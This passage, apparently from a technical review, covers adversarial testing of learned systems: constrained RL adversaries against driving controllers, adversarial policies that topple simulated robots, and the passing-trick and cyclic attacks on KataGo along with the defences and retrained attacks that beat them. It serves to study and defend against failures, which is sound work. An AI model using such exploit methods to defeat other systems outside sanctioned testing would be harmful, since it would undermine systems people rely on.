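| Keeps every rule; the system stays safe by 3 | – | −3 |
| Only speeds | 1 | −10 |
| Runs a red light and speeds | 2 | −20 |
| Only reverses | 3 | −30 |

The reversing adversary loses 30 even though it obeys the speed limit and the red light, because M includes the lower-priority rules whether or not the adversary broke them. If each broken rule instead carried a separate penalty of 10, the adversary would lose 10 for reversing and 20 for breaking both lower-priority rules, so an adversary that could cause a crash either way would learn to reverse.

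The penalty is flat, which makes training harder. Reversing briefly loses as much as reversing for the whole run, so an adversary that breaks the top rule in every early run gets no indication of how to do better. The reward also counts a margin of exactly zero as a violation, so a pursuer that moves one cell per step violates a speed limit of one cell per step. Setting the limit at 1.5 cells fixes this without permitting any faster move.

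The ranking argument has another gap, because it compares single runs while reinforcement learning maximises an average. Suppose the simulator is partly random and B is again 10. One adversary always keeps the rules and makes the system fail by 1, for an average of 1. Another makes it fail by 2 in 95% of runs and speeds in the other 5%, for an average of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4. Training would favour the second adversary, so testers need to check each failing run against the constraints before they count it. Zeng and colleagues' tool does this by accepting a scenario only if it satisfies the same formulas that guided the search.

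The margin also depends on the whole run, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to future reward. Two pursuits can reach the same positions at step 10 but have different prospects because in one of them the pursuer already caught the evader at step 4. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) warns that this dependence on history can destabilise training or make it diverge, particularly for Q-learning, which learns action values. An older remedy, used in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), adds recent history to the state. For the pursuit, adding the smallest distance so far and the current step number would be enough. The adversary in the cruise-control study of Qin and colleagues observes only the gap and the two speeds.

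### Reuse from nearby starting states

Qin and colleagues prove three theorems about when a trained adversary keeps working. One of them concerns new starting states. Let V*(x) be the value of a start x, the discounted reward that an optimal adversary would collect from it. Suppose that such an adversary keeps all its constraints from start x₀ and makes the system fail with margin τ. Now take another start x₀′ whose value differs from that of x₀ by less than δ, where δ is smaller than γ^T × B. The adversary will keep its constraints from there too, and the margin of the failure will be at least:

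τ − δ / γ^T

The proof begins with V*(x₀) = γ^T × τ, which holds because only the last step gives a reward. If the adversary broke a constraint from the new start, the value there would be −γ^T × B or lower, and the two values would differ by more than δ allows. Both final rewards are therefore margins, and dividing the gap between the values by γ^T gives the gap between the margins.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a margin of 2 and a value gap of 0.1, γ^T is about 0.134 after 200 steps. The new margin is then at least 2 − 0.1/0.134, or about 1.25, so the system is certain to fail again. After 1,000 steps, γ^T is about 0.000043 and the bound drops to roughly −2,300, which is too low to guarantee a failure. The value gap would have to be below about 0.00009 to guarantee one.

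That threshold is less severe than it looks, because discounting shrinks the values by the same factor. The failing start has a value of only about 0.00009. But errors in a learned value do not shrink with it, so an error of 0.001 shifts the bound by less than 0.01 at 200 steps and by about 23 at 1,000. Testers could avoid this problem by setting γ to 1, as in the aircraft tests, since all runs have the same length and only the last step gives a reward.

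The theorem's condition concerns the values of starts, not their positions. Two starts a metre apart can have very different values if the car can just brake in time from one of them, and the theorem doesn't identify which neighbouring starts will also lead to failure. But a tester can use learned values as a filter, checking the value of a new start before simulating it. The filter worked well on a 10×10 grid. Qin and colleagues trained a pursuer from 100 random starts, picked some from which it had won, and tried other starts of similar value. It won from 97% of those within 1 of the original value, 99% within 0.1, and all within 0.01.

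### Imperfect training

No real adversary is exactly optimal, so Qin and colleagues extend the result to one whose training stopped early. Suppose the learned value of every state is within α of the true one, and the learned values of the two starts differ by at most β. The guaranteed margin becomes:

τ − (2α + β) / γ^T

The error α counts twice because the estimate can be wrong at both starts. In the 200-step example, β = 0.1 and α = 0.05 give a guaranteed margin of about 0.5. If α rises to 0.1, the bound falls to about −0.24 and the guarantee no longer holds.

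α is unknown for a deep network. Some algorithms, such as value iteration, bound their own error, but Qin and colleagues concede that value iteration does not scale to large state spaces and that deep Q-learning, which they use in the driving studies, may not converge. The proof also bounds what an optimal adversary could achieve from the new start, but an adversary with nearly correct values can still pick the wrong action when two options are close in value, and one early mistake may prevent it from causing the crash.

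In a direct test in the later paper, Qin and colleagues froze an adversary trained to drive in front of a car with adaptive cruise control and ran it from thousands of new starts. Each run had 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Largest value gap β | Guaranteed margin | Starts tried | Starts that led to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 1,225 | 1,192 (97.3%) |
| 0.2 | −0.089 | 1,633 | 1,565 (95.8%) |
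| 0.5 | −0.455 | 1,883 | 1,565 (83.1%) |
| 1 | −1.067 | 3,159 | 1,565 (49.5%) |
| 2 | −2.289 | 3,571 | 1,565 (43.8%) |

The guaranteed margin in the top row is positive, so all 1,225 of those starts should have led to a failure, but 33 did not. Qin and colleagues point out that the average margin stayed above the bound in every row. However, the theorem applies to each run, and some runs can fall below the bound even when the average does not. At least one assumption must have been false, most likely the assumption that training had come close enough to the optimum.

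In practice, the learned values were a better guide than the theory gives reason to expect. Widening the gap from 0.2 to 2 added 1,938 starts but no failures. The value estimate had almost perfectly separated the starts where this adversary wins from those where it loses.

### Changed dynamics

Developers mostly want to know whether an old adversary still works on a new version of their system. The remaining theorem addresses this question using approximate bisimulation, a concept from control theory. Two systems are ε-approximately bisimilar if their states can be paired so that paired states are at most ε apart and any move in one system has a counterpart in the other, under the same action, that leads to another pair. If two such systems start together and receive the same actions, they stay within ε of each other for the whole run.

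Qin and colleagues require this closeness for every quantity in the formulas, such as the gap between two cars. If the adversary made the old system fail by a margin τ, and ε is smaller than τ, the new system fails too. For example, if the old car came 1 metre too close and the new car's gap never differs from the old car's by more than half a metre, the new car comes at least half a metre too close.

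They also conclude that the adversary will still respect its constraints, and for that the stated condition is too weak. Suppose a constraint requires a merging car to stay more than 5 metres ahead of the car under test. In the old system it was 5.2 metres ahead, a margin of 0.2. With ε = 0.5, it may be only 4.7 metres ahead in the new system, and the crash no longer counts. The lemma behind their proof preserves a formula only if the change is smaller than that formula's own margin, so the condition should be:

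ε < the smallest of τ and the margins of all the constraints

A constraint on the adversary's own speed is less of a concern, because the same accelerations give the adversary the same speeds whatever the other car does.

Bisimulation compares the two systems under the same accelerations, but a policy chooses its accelerations from what it observes. In the new system it observes a slightly different state, so it may choose differently, and the runs can then diverge. The theorem therefore applies if the adversary repeats its old actions or chooses them as though it were still facing the old system. It would apply equally well to a recorded sequence of actions, so the argument for using a policy instead of a recording depends on changes to the system that are too large for the proof to cover.

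The effects of small changes to a vehicle can also accumulate. If the new version accelerates by 0.1 metres per second squared more than the old one for 20 seconds, it ends up 20 metres further on. A controller that corrects its distance will limit this drift, but quantifying ε requires analysing models of both versions, which testers who treat the system as a black box don't have.

### Results on changed grids

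The measured results are better than the theory guarantees. Qin and colleagues trained one pursuer on a 4×4 grid, against an evader that moves two cells per step, from all 240 possible starting positions. They then changed the grid size or the evader's step size without retraining the pursuer, and compared it with one that follows a randomly chosen policy.

| Test | Trained pursuer | Random pursuer |
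|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid, evader moves 2 cells (as in training) | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| 2×2 grid | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5×5 grid | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10×10 grid | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| Evader moves 1 cell | 67.9% | 7.1% |
| Evader moves 3 cells | 72.5% | 2.9% |
| Evader moves 4 cells | 72.5% | 2.9% |

The success rates of random pursuers vary a good deal from one random policy to another. Ten random pursuers averaged 9.8% on the training grid, so the trained pursuer was about seven times as successful as the average random one, not more than twenty times as the table's top row implies.

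On the 10×10 grid, the pursuer still did about 28 times as well as the random one, but it won from only 917 of 9,900 starts. The drop may be partly because the pursuer has further to go on a large grid, and partly because it faces situations that never occur on a small one. The comparison does not include a pursuer trained on the 10×10 grid against the same two-cell evader, which would show how much each factor contributes.

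The pursuer caught the faster evaders slightly more often, possibly because the evader's simple rule drives it into walls and corners sooner when its steps are longer. Whatever the reason, an evader's speed on a 4×4 grid is a poor measure of how hard it is to catch, so the steady success rates do not show that the pursuer had adapted to stronger opponents.

To test bisimulation, Qin and colleagues trained another pursuer on a 10×10 grid and then divided every cell into smaller ones. The evader moved on the fine grid, while the pursuer kept choosing the action it had learned for the original, larger cell, as the theorem requires. The pursuer won from 89% of random starts when each cell became a 3×3 block and from 78% with 5×5 blocks. When it lost, either its training had not converged or its margin was too small for the size of the change.

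All these comparisons are with random pursuers. Qin and colleagues argue convincingly, from an example, that a recorded sequence of moves fails when the start changes, but they did not replay recorded sequences from the same starts and count how often they worked. The experiments therefore show that training helps, but they do not measure a trained policy's advantage over a good collection of recordings.

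### Cruise control, a lane change and a yellow light

The driving studies use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each study, the adversary drives one car and a simple handwritten controller drives the car under test.

In the cruise-control study introduced earlier, the adversary drives the lead car. It must keep its speed between a minimum of 0.1, so that it can neither stop nor reverse, and the speed limit. The specification requires at least 4.7 metres between the front bumpers of the two cars, which is one car length of 4.54 metres plus 16 centimetres. The follower sets its throttle from the formula

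u = K_p (gap − 4.7) + K_d (lead speed − own speed)

where K_p and K_d are fixed numbers, and the result is cut off at the strongest acceleration and braking available. This controller tries to hold a gap of 4.7 metres, which is also the gap at which it fails. It has nothing in reserve when the lead car brakes, and a competent adversary ought to beat it often.

In the lane-change study, the adversary drives in the left lane of a highway and tries to merge so that the car under test hits it. The car under test predicts the sideways distance between them a short time ahead and brakes hard if that distance is too small. The rules require the adversary to be well ahead when it merges. During training, it first changed lanes too far away to cause a crash, later forced a crash by breaking the rules, and finally learned to cause one while following them.

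In the yellow-light study, the adversary drives ahead of the other car towards a traffic light that turns red after two seconds. It wins if the follower is caught in the intersection on red, but it may not run the red light itself. The adversary learned to clear the intersection on yellow while the follower braked too late. The follower's rule helps to explain this. It is based on how far the car will travel under full braking before the light changes, and the car may still be moving at that point.

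| Study | Training | Hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, table of action values | – | 4.83 | 55.8% |
| Cruise control, deep network | – | 1.93 | 54.8% |
| Lane change | 106 episodes | 2.53 | 71% |
| Lane change | 206 episodes | 4.71 | 72.4% |
| Lane change | 371 episodes | 9.44 | 75.8% |
| Yellow light | 162 episodes | 1.88 | about 60% |
| Yellow light | 247 episodes | 2.59 | 64% |

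Simulation takes up most of the training time, at about half a minute per cruise-control run. The lane-change adversary reached a 71% success rate after 106 episodes, and training for nearly four times as long added less than five percentage points. This quick success suggests that the controllers were easy to defeat. These studies did not compare the adversaries with a random driver, so the success rates alone are not enough to tell how much the adversaries had learned.

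The driving adversaries also worked from new starting conditions. One known failure of the cruise controller began with both cars at speed 12 and a gap of 15, and the same adversary also caused failures when the lead car started faster or slower and when the gap was larger or smaller. It found no failures near some other known ones, which Qin and colleagues attributed to incomplete training. The lane-change adversary caused failures from several neighbouring starting conditions that it had not encountered in training.

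Neither paper reports running a driving adversary against a changed car. Qin and colleagues altered the opponent's behaviour only in the grid world, yet they recommend the method for testing changed cars. Their later version describes developers who merge small software changes every day and need a quick test before each one. Twenty runs with a frozen adversary would take about ten minutes. The proposal is sensible, but a pass would be hard to interpret. If an adversary's win rate falls from 55% to 5% after an update, the update may have fixed the fault or moved it to a place where the old adversary never goes. Retraining the adversary on the new version would help to show which had happened.

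### Evidence from later driving research

Other groups have since tested adversaries on cars they were not trained against. The highway adversary of Feng and colleagues still gave accurate crash rates for a second driving model, while Corso and Kochenderfer assembled a set of cars with different blind spots on which one another's adversaries did badly. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an adversary trained to produce scenarios with a clear assignment of responsibility. The adversary was then frozen and the planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes, was replaced. The attribution rate, as judged by a reference model called FSM, was 87.8% with a simpler version of the original planner and 86.0% with a planner of a different architecture. Very few scenarios were physically infeasible in either case.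 The rate was 76.4% on recorded traffic from another source, and lower still at roundabouts.

These figures measure who was responsible rather than how often the car failed, so they cannot be compared with the success rates of Qin and colleagues. They do show that a constrained driving adversary can remain useful against a different car without retraining, which the cruise-control and lane-change studies do not show.

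Reuse matters because training an adversary takes a lot of computation if it is used to find failures only once. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained adversary with cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples settings for a scripted manoeuvre and shifts its sampling towards those that worked best. The adversary has to make other cars crash while staying safe itself, a condition written in a closely related logic. In 1,000 simulations of multi-lane traffic, the adversary found about 155 failures and the search about 118. In a single-lane line of cars, the search found 528 and the adversary 104.

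The trained adversary's simulations were also slower, at about 7 seconds each in both settings, compared with 2.2 for the search in multi-lane traffic and 3.6 in the single lane. At those speeds, the adversary would find roughly 77 failures per hour of simulation in multi-lane traffic, and the search 190. The search therefore had the higher hourly rate in both settings. Chang and colleagues found the adversary's failures more realistic on average, judging by how far its driving departed from a normal driver's, but results varied widely between runs. They did not reuse the adversary on a changed system, where the extra time it takes might be worthwhile.

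The rules constrain the adversary's behavior but do not ensure that the other car can avoid a collision, and better training cannot fix this. A lead car can respect the speed limit, never reverse, merge from ahead as required and still brake so abruptly that no driver could avoid hitting it. Zeng and colleagues therefore require in the specification that the car under test be able to avoid the collision. Their tool starts from an existing traffic scene and computes the attack against a car that has not yet reacted. It then holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for a legitimate response by the car under test, which may react only once the attack becomes observable.

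The order matters because when a program optimises both cars together, the terms that keep the tested car safe can also push the attacker away and cancel the attack. The attacker can also keep adjusting to the other car's response until a cut-in becomes a path that would have hit that car had it not reacted. With the roles separated, Zeng and colleagues produced valid scenarios at a rate 0.14 higher than with a weighted objective tuned for each type of scenario. They also used a language model to turn written descriptions into formulas, and obtained at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that their data could express. Each path that their method produces is fixed and belongs to a particular scene, so it lacks a policy's flexibility. But testers could apply the same check to a trained adversary by holding its path fixed after each crash and searching for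 a manoeuvre that would have let the other car avoid the collision.

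## Simulated robots and Go programs beaten by trained opponents

Driving adversaries need extra rules because a car can cause crashes that no other driver could avoid. Games with a winner and a loser avoid much of this problem. If the players take each side equally often, no legal opponent can expect to win more games than it loses against a perfect player, so an opponent that regularly does has found a weakness. Gleave and colleagues chose such games for their simulated robots, and later researchers used the same approach against Go programs that play far better than any human.

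### Four robot contests

Bansal and colleagues had designed the contests and released trained robots for them in 2018. Each robot had learned by playing against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. It observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four contests:

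- *You Shall Not Pass*: a runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker tries to prevent it.
- *Kick and Defend*: a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.
- *Sumo Humans*: two human-shaped robots share a round arena, and one wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- *Sumo Ants*: the same contest between four-legged robots.

They froze the released robots and trained adversaries against them with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each adversary received a reward only at the end of a contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million time steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% as many as the robots had. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

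In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary won 86% of contests, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without the adversary touching it. The adversary in *Kick and Defend* didn't stand up either, and it also beat most of its opponents more often than the normal players did.

In *Sumo Humans*, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One of the three frozen robots fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of contests, a lower share than the best normal opponents won. In *Sumo Ants*, the adversaries did poorly.

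### Winning without playing well

Gleave and colleagues suspected that the adversary in *You Shall Not Pass* won by influencing what the runner saw. To test this, they replaced the part of the runner's input that describes the opponent's joints with constant values typical of the start of a contest. The runner was otherwise unchanged but could no longer see what its opponent was doing.

| Opponent | Opponent's wins, runner can see it | Opponent's wins, runner cannot see it |
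|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Against a normal blocker, the runner does better when it can see its opponent. Against the adversary, a runner that cannot see its opponent wins 99% of the time, so the adversary is not physically blocking it. The adversary beats the sighted runner by holding its body in positions that make the runner's network choose bad movements.

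Any strange opponent might have this effect, so the experiments also included one that moved at random and one that didn't move. These won less than 1% of the time in *You Shall Not Pass* and both sumo contests. They won 30% to 50% of the time in *Kick and Defend*, which makes a high win rate there less impressive.

The robots' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues fitted a probability model to activations recorded during contests with a normal opponent. Under this model, the activations that the adversary caused were the least likely, but those from the random opponent were only slightly more likely. Since the random opponent almost never won outside *Kick and Defend*, unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the failures. The adversary had found the particular unfamiliar inputs that lead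 to a fall. Unusual activations also seem to be an unreliable sign of an attack, because in *Sumo Humans*, normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to caused activations as unlikely as those from the random opponent.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of joints the adversary controls may matter. Suppose the runner's network adds up n numbers describing the opponent's body, each multiplied by a weight of size w, and the opponent can shift each number up or down by ε. Random shifts partly cancel, typically changing the sum by w × ε × √n. An adversary that chooses every shift to move the sum in the same direction changes it by w × ε × n. This is √n times as much, so its advantage over random movement grows with the number of joint positions it controls.

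Gleave and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the two sumo contests. The adversary's body position takes 24 numbers to describe in *Sumo Humans* and 15 in *Sumo Ants*, and the adversaries won far more often in *Sumo Humans*. This agrees with the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, whatever it observes. In the simplified calculation, going from 15 numbers to 24 raises the adversary's advantage only from 3.9 to 4.9, which seems too little to explain the whole difference in win rates.

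The researchers then trained the runner further against its adversary, whose win rate dropped to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Retraining another runner against both the adversary and normal blockers mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker still won 57% of contests, about ten percentage points more than before. New adversaries trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had. They also beat the original runner, but they won differently, by lying in the runner's way and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues consider this progress because the adversary could no longer win by confusing the runner from a distance.

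### A search that predicts KataGo's replies

The robots played their sports worse than people do, so they might have failed only because their skill was limited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, to test whether a much more skilled system would also fail.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, each trying to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point next to it.

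KataGo's neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play directly from those probabilities or search ahead first, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. Without search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

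The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They used this access in the adversary's own search. A Go program normally assumes that its opponent thinks as it does, so its search concentrates on the replies that its own network rates as strongest. The adversary's search instead draws each reply from KataGo's move probabilities. On its own turns, it explores the move c with the highest score:

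V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions explored after c, and p(c) is the probability the adversary's network assigns to c. N is the number of positions explored so far from the current position, counting the current one, and n(c) is the number explored after c. Both counts exclude positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game is over. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, like the one in the tree search of the aircraft tests, and the constant α sets its size.

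The difference matters most for traps. Suppose only one reply defeats a trap, and KataGo's network chooses it 10% of the time. A normal search finds that reply and gives the trap a value near zero, while the adversary's search estimates that the trap will work about 90% of the time.

This prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search, and it underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating KataGo's full search at each of its turns. This raised one early adversary's win rate against KataGo with 8 visits from 15% to 88%. But it multiplies the required compute by KataGo's search budget, so they couldn't use it against KataGo with thousands of visits.

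The adversary started from random weights, so it would have lost nearly every early game against a strong opponent, which is the cold-start problem again. It therefore trained first against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one when it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest version, it played against that version with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits. It could also learn from lost games, because its network was also trained to predict things other than the winner, such as which player would own each point at the end of the game.

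### The passing trick and the cyclic attack

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. KataGo was set to use computer scoring rules, which gave it no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, so it lost.

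Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass while a move might still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games, but the patch introduced a new fault. In positions called *seki*, whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so passing may be the right choice. The patched program had to move, and another adversary learned to set up these positions.

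Further training against the patched program produced the cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on passing. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply shortly before the capture, often one move before.

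| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

With 50 games in each of the last two rows, the true rates could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. Search clearly helps KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and more search gave it no further benefit.

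Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, and a later, higher estimate of KataGo's total lowers the share to 10%. The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The robot contests were circular in the same way. The adversary beat the normal runner but lost to the blinded one, which did worse than the normal runner against all other opponents.

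### Other programs and human players

Without retraining, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should never have won. Its search also still predicted KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted the other programs' moves.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. In normal games on an online server, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were using 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

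The low transfer rates therefore understated how common the weakness was among Go programs. Pelrine could adapt the strategy to another program's play much better than the frozen network could.

### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a cyclic attack under way as the starting points for 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, KataGo could win all 50 test games against the original adversary using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the defended program for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

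Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later KataGo versions and tried two other defences. The table shows their main results alongside the earlier ones. Compute is the total used to train the adversary, including the older adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the program.

| Program attacked | Visits | Adversary | Compute | Win rate |
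|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, cyclic positions in training | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 512 | New "gift" attack | 6% | 91% |
| | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% |
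| | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Separately trained cyclic | 5% | 81% |
| | 4,096 | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 59% |
| | 65,536 | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 42% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% |

The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 65% to 75% as KataGo's defensive training continues. Each rate comes from a different adversary, so the rise doesn't show that defensive training made KataGo weaker. The later adversaries may just have been trained better.

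In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones that a human would not offer. It must then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

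For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training its adversary. In each of nine rounds, the program played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. With enough search, the program learned to beat every adversary it had practised against, usually more than 95% of the time. But the ninth-round adversary, trained after the program's last improvement, beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. All the adversaries used a ring, but its size and the stones inside it varied. These variations make little difference to a human defender, but the program could not reliably use what it had learned about one against the next.

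An outside adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of that program's training compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training didn't help. The defence therefore made attacks that work against deep search harder to find, and the ninth-round adversary needed more than three times as much compute as the original. The defence also appears to have weakened the program's play, since the undefended KataGo beat the defended program in 66% of their games.

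Over these nine rounds, new adversaries usually beat older versions of the program, but old adversaries rarely beat newer ones. The same happened with the robots, where adversaries trained against retrained runners also beat the original. Developers want the opposite, an adversary trained on the current version that works on later ones. However, these programs had trained specifically to beat the old adversaries, so an update made for other reasons might leave the weakness in place. An adversary that has stopped working can also be a good starting point for training the next one, as it was for KataGo.

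The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players. The original adversary, without retraining, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table is high because this program had little training and the figure includes the original adversary's training. The retraining alone took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 GPU-days to train the program.

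Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these weaknesses. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges, because its opponent has no incentive to play into them either. They didn't test this hypothesis by training a Go program another way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding attacks faster. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them.

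Defences designed for other kinds of attack may not work against adversarial agents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its agents against CAMP, a defence designed to counter tampering with the environment, and found that CAMP had no effect on them.

### Measuring the distance from unbeatable play

Exploitability, introduced earlier as performance against the worst possible opponent, has an exact definition in zero-sum games. Let π be the frozen policy, b the best response to it, and v the result that perfect players would get. Then:

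exploitability(π) = u(b, π) − v

where u is the average payoff to the player using b. Rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, makes a simple example. Perfect players choose each option a third of the time, so v is 0. Suppose a program plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The best response is always paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the program's exploitability is 0.25.

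Suppose a trained adversary has learned to play paper only half the time and rock otherwise. Rock breaks even against this program, so the adversary earns 0.125 on average. This shows that the program is exploitable by at least 0.125, but a tester who doesn't know the best response can't tell how much more a better adversary could win.

Timbers and colleagues measured this gap in games and against opponents simple enough that the best possible strategy can be computed exactly. Like Wang and colleagues, they trained an adversary that consults the frozen policy during its search. For poker, the adversary also uses that policy to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the opponent's bets so far. Against an opponent that plays two-player limit poker at random, the best possible strategy wins 4.4 big blinds per hand, averaged over the two seats (a big blind is the larger of the two forced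 opening bets). Their adversary won 3.98, about 90% of the maximum, while an older method based on a short search and a handwritten estimate won about 2.85, or 65%. Both results are valid lower bounds on the opponent's exploitability, but a tester who had used only the older method would have missed about a third of it.

These opponents were far simpler than a strong Go program, so the 90% figure for them can't be used to estimate how close an adversary comes to the maximum against such a program. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary of Timbers and colleagues won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits against a version of the Go program AlphaZero, but a perfect opponent might have won every game.

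Exploitability has another drawback as a measure of quality. KataGo without search lost all 1,048 of its test games, as would a program that resigns on its first move. On this evidence the two are equally exploitable, yet finding the attack on KataGo took thousands of GPU-days, while anyone can beat the program that resigns. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at a chosen rate. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this measure, rather than the lower bound it gives on exploitability, because somebody may find a method that needs less compute. For a win rate of 50%, the measure can't exceed the compute used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half its games. Attacks that used 5% or 10% of that compute are informative because they are far below this limit.

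Testers can also look for weaknesses without training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches directly for situations in which a system plays badly. The method doesn't depend on how the system works inside, but it doesn't produce an opponent that can respond to what the system does next.

### Whether legal moves are enough

An engineer might reasonably doubt the value of a test in which a robot falls over because another robot is lying on the floor, since no sensible opponent would play that way. The Go adversaries also make moves that no competent player would choose. In the driving tests, this kind of behaviour was a reason to add constraints.

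Losses to strange play still count as failures if the play is legal. Neither the robots nor the Go adversaries had any special powers. The Go adversary could only place stones or pass, and the rules don't require sensible moves. In traffic, one driver's strange behaviour can leave another with no way to avoid a crash. But the simulated runner could have won by ignoring its opponent, and KataGo could have won by capturing a group that any amateur would have captured.

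This suggests judging a failure by whether an ordinary player could have avoided it, rather than by whether the adversary's play looks normal. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at well-chosen moments and without hindsight, could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. None of their defended programs met this standard, because amateurs can counter the attacks almost every time. Zeng and colleagues apply similar reasoning to driving scenarios when they check whether the car under test could have avoided the collision.

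Requiring an adversary to play legally is a good constraint only if the rules match the system's intended use. The passing trick worked because the computer rules counted stones that human players would normally agree to remove as dead. Under human scoring, KataGo would have won those games. Wang and colleagues were right to call them losses, since KataGo had trained and played under the computer rules, but someone who only plays against people could ignore the failure. The rules also matter in the sumo contests. If a robot fell before its opponent touched it, Bansal and colleagues had counted the contest as a draw, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss. Some of the adversary's sumo wins may therefore be results that the robots had never trained to avoid.

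The rarity of such play is a weaker objection here than in traffic, because an opponent in a game can choose to play that way. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before them. An estimate based on earlier games would have put the chance of a cyclic attack close to zero. Once the attack was public, human players began using it to beat the strongest programs available.

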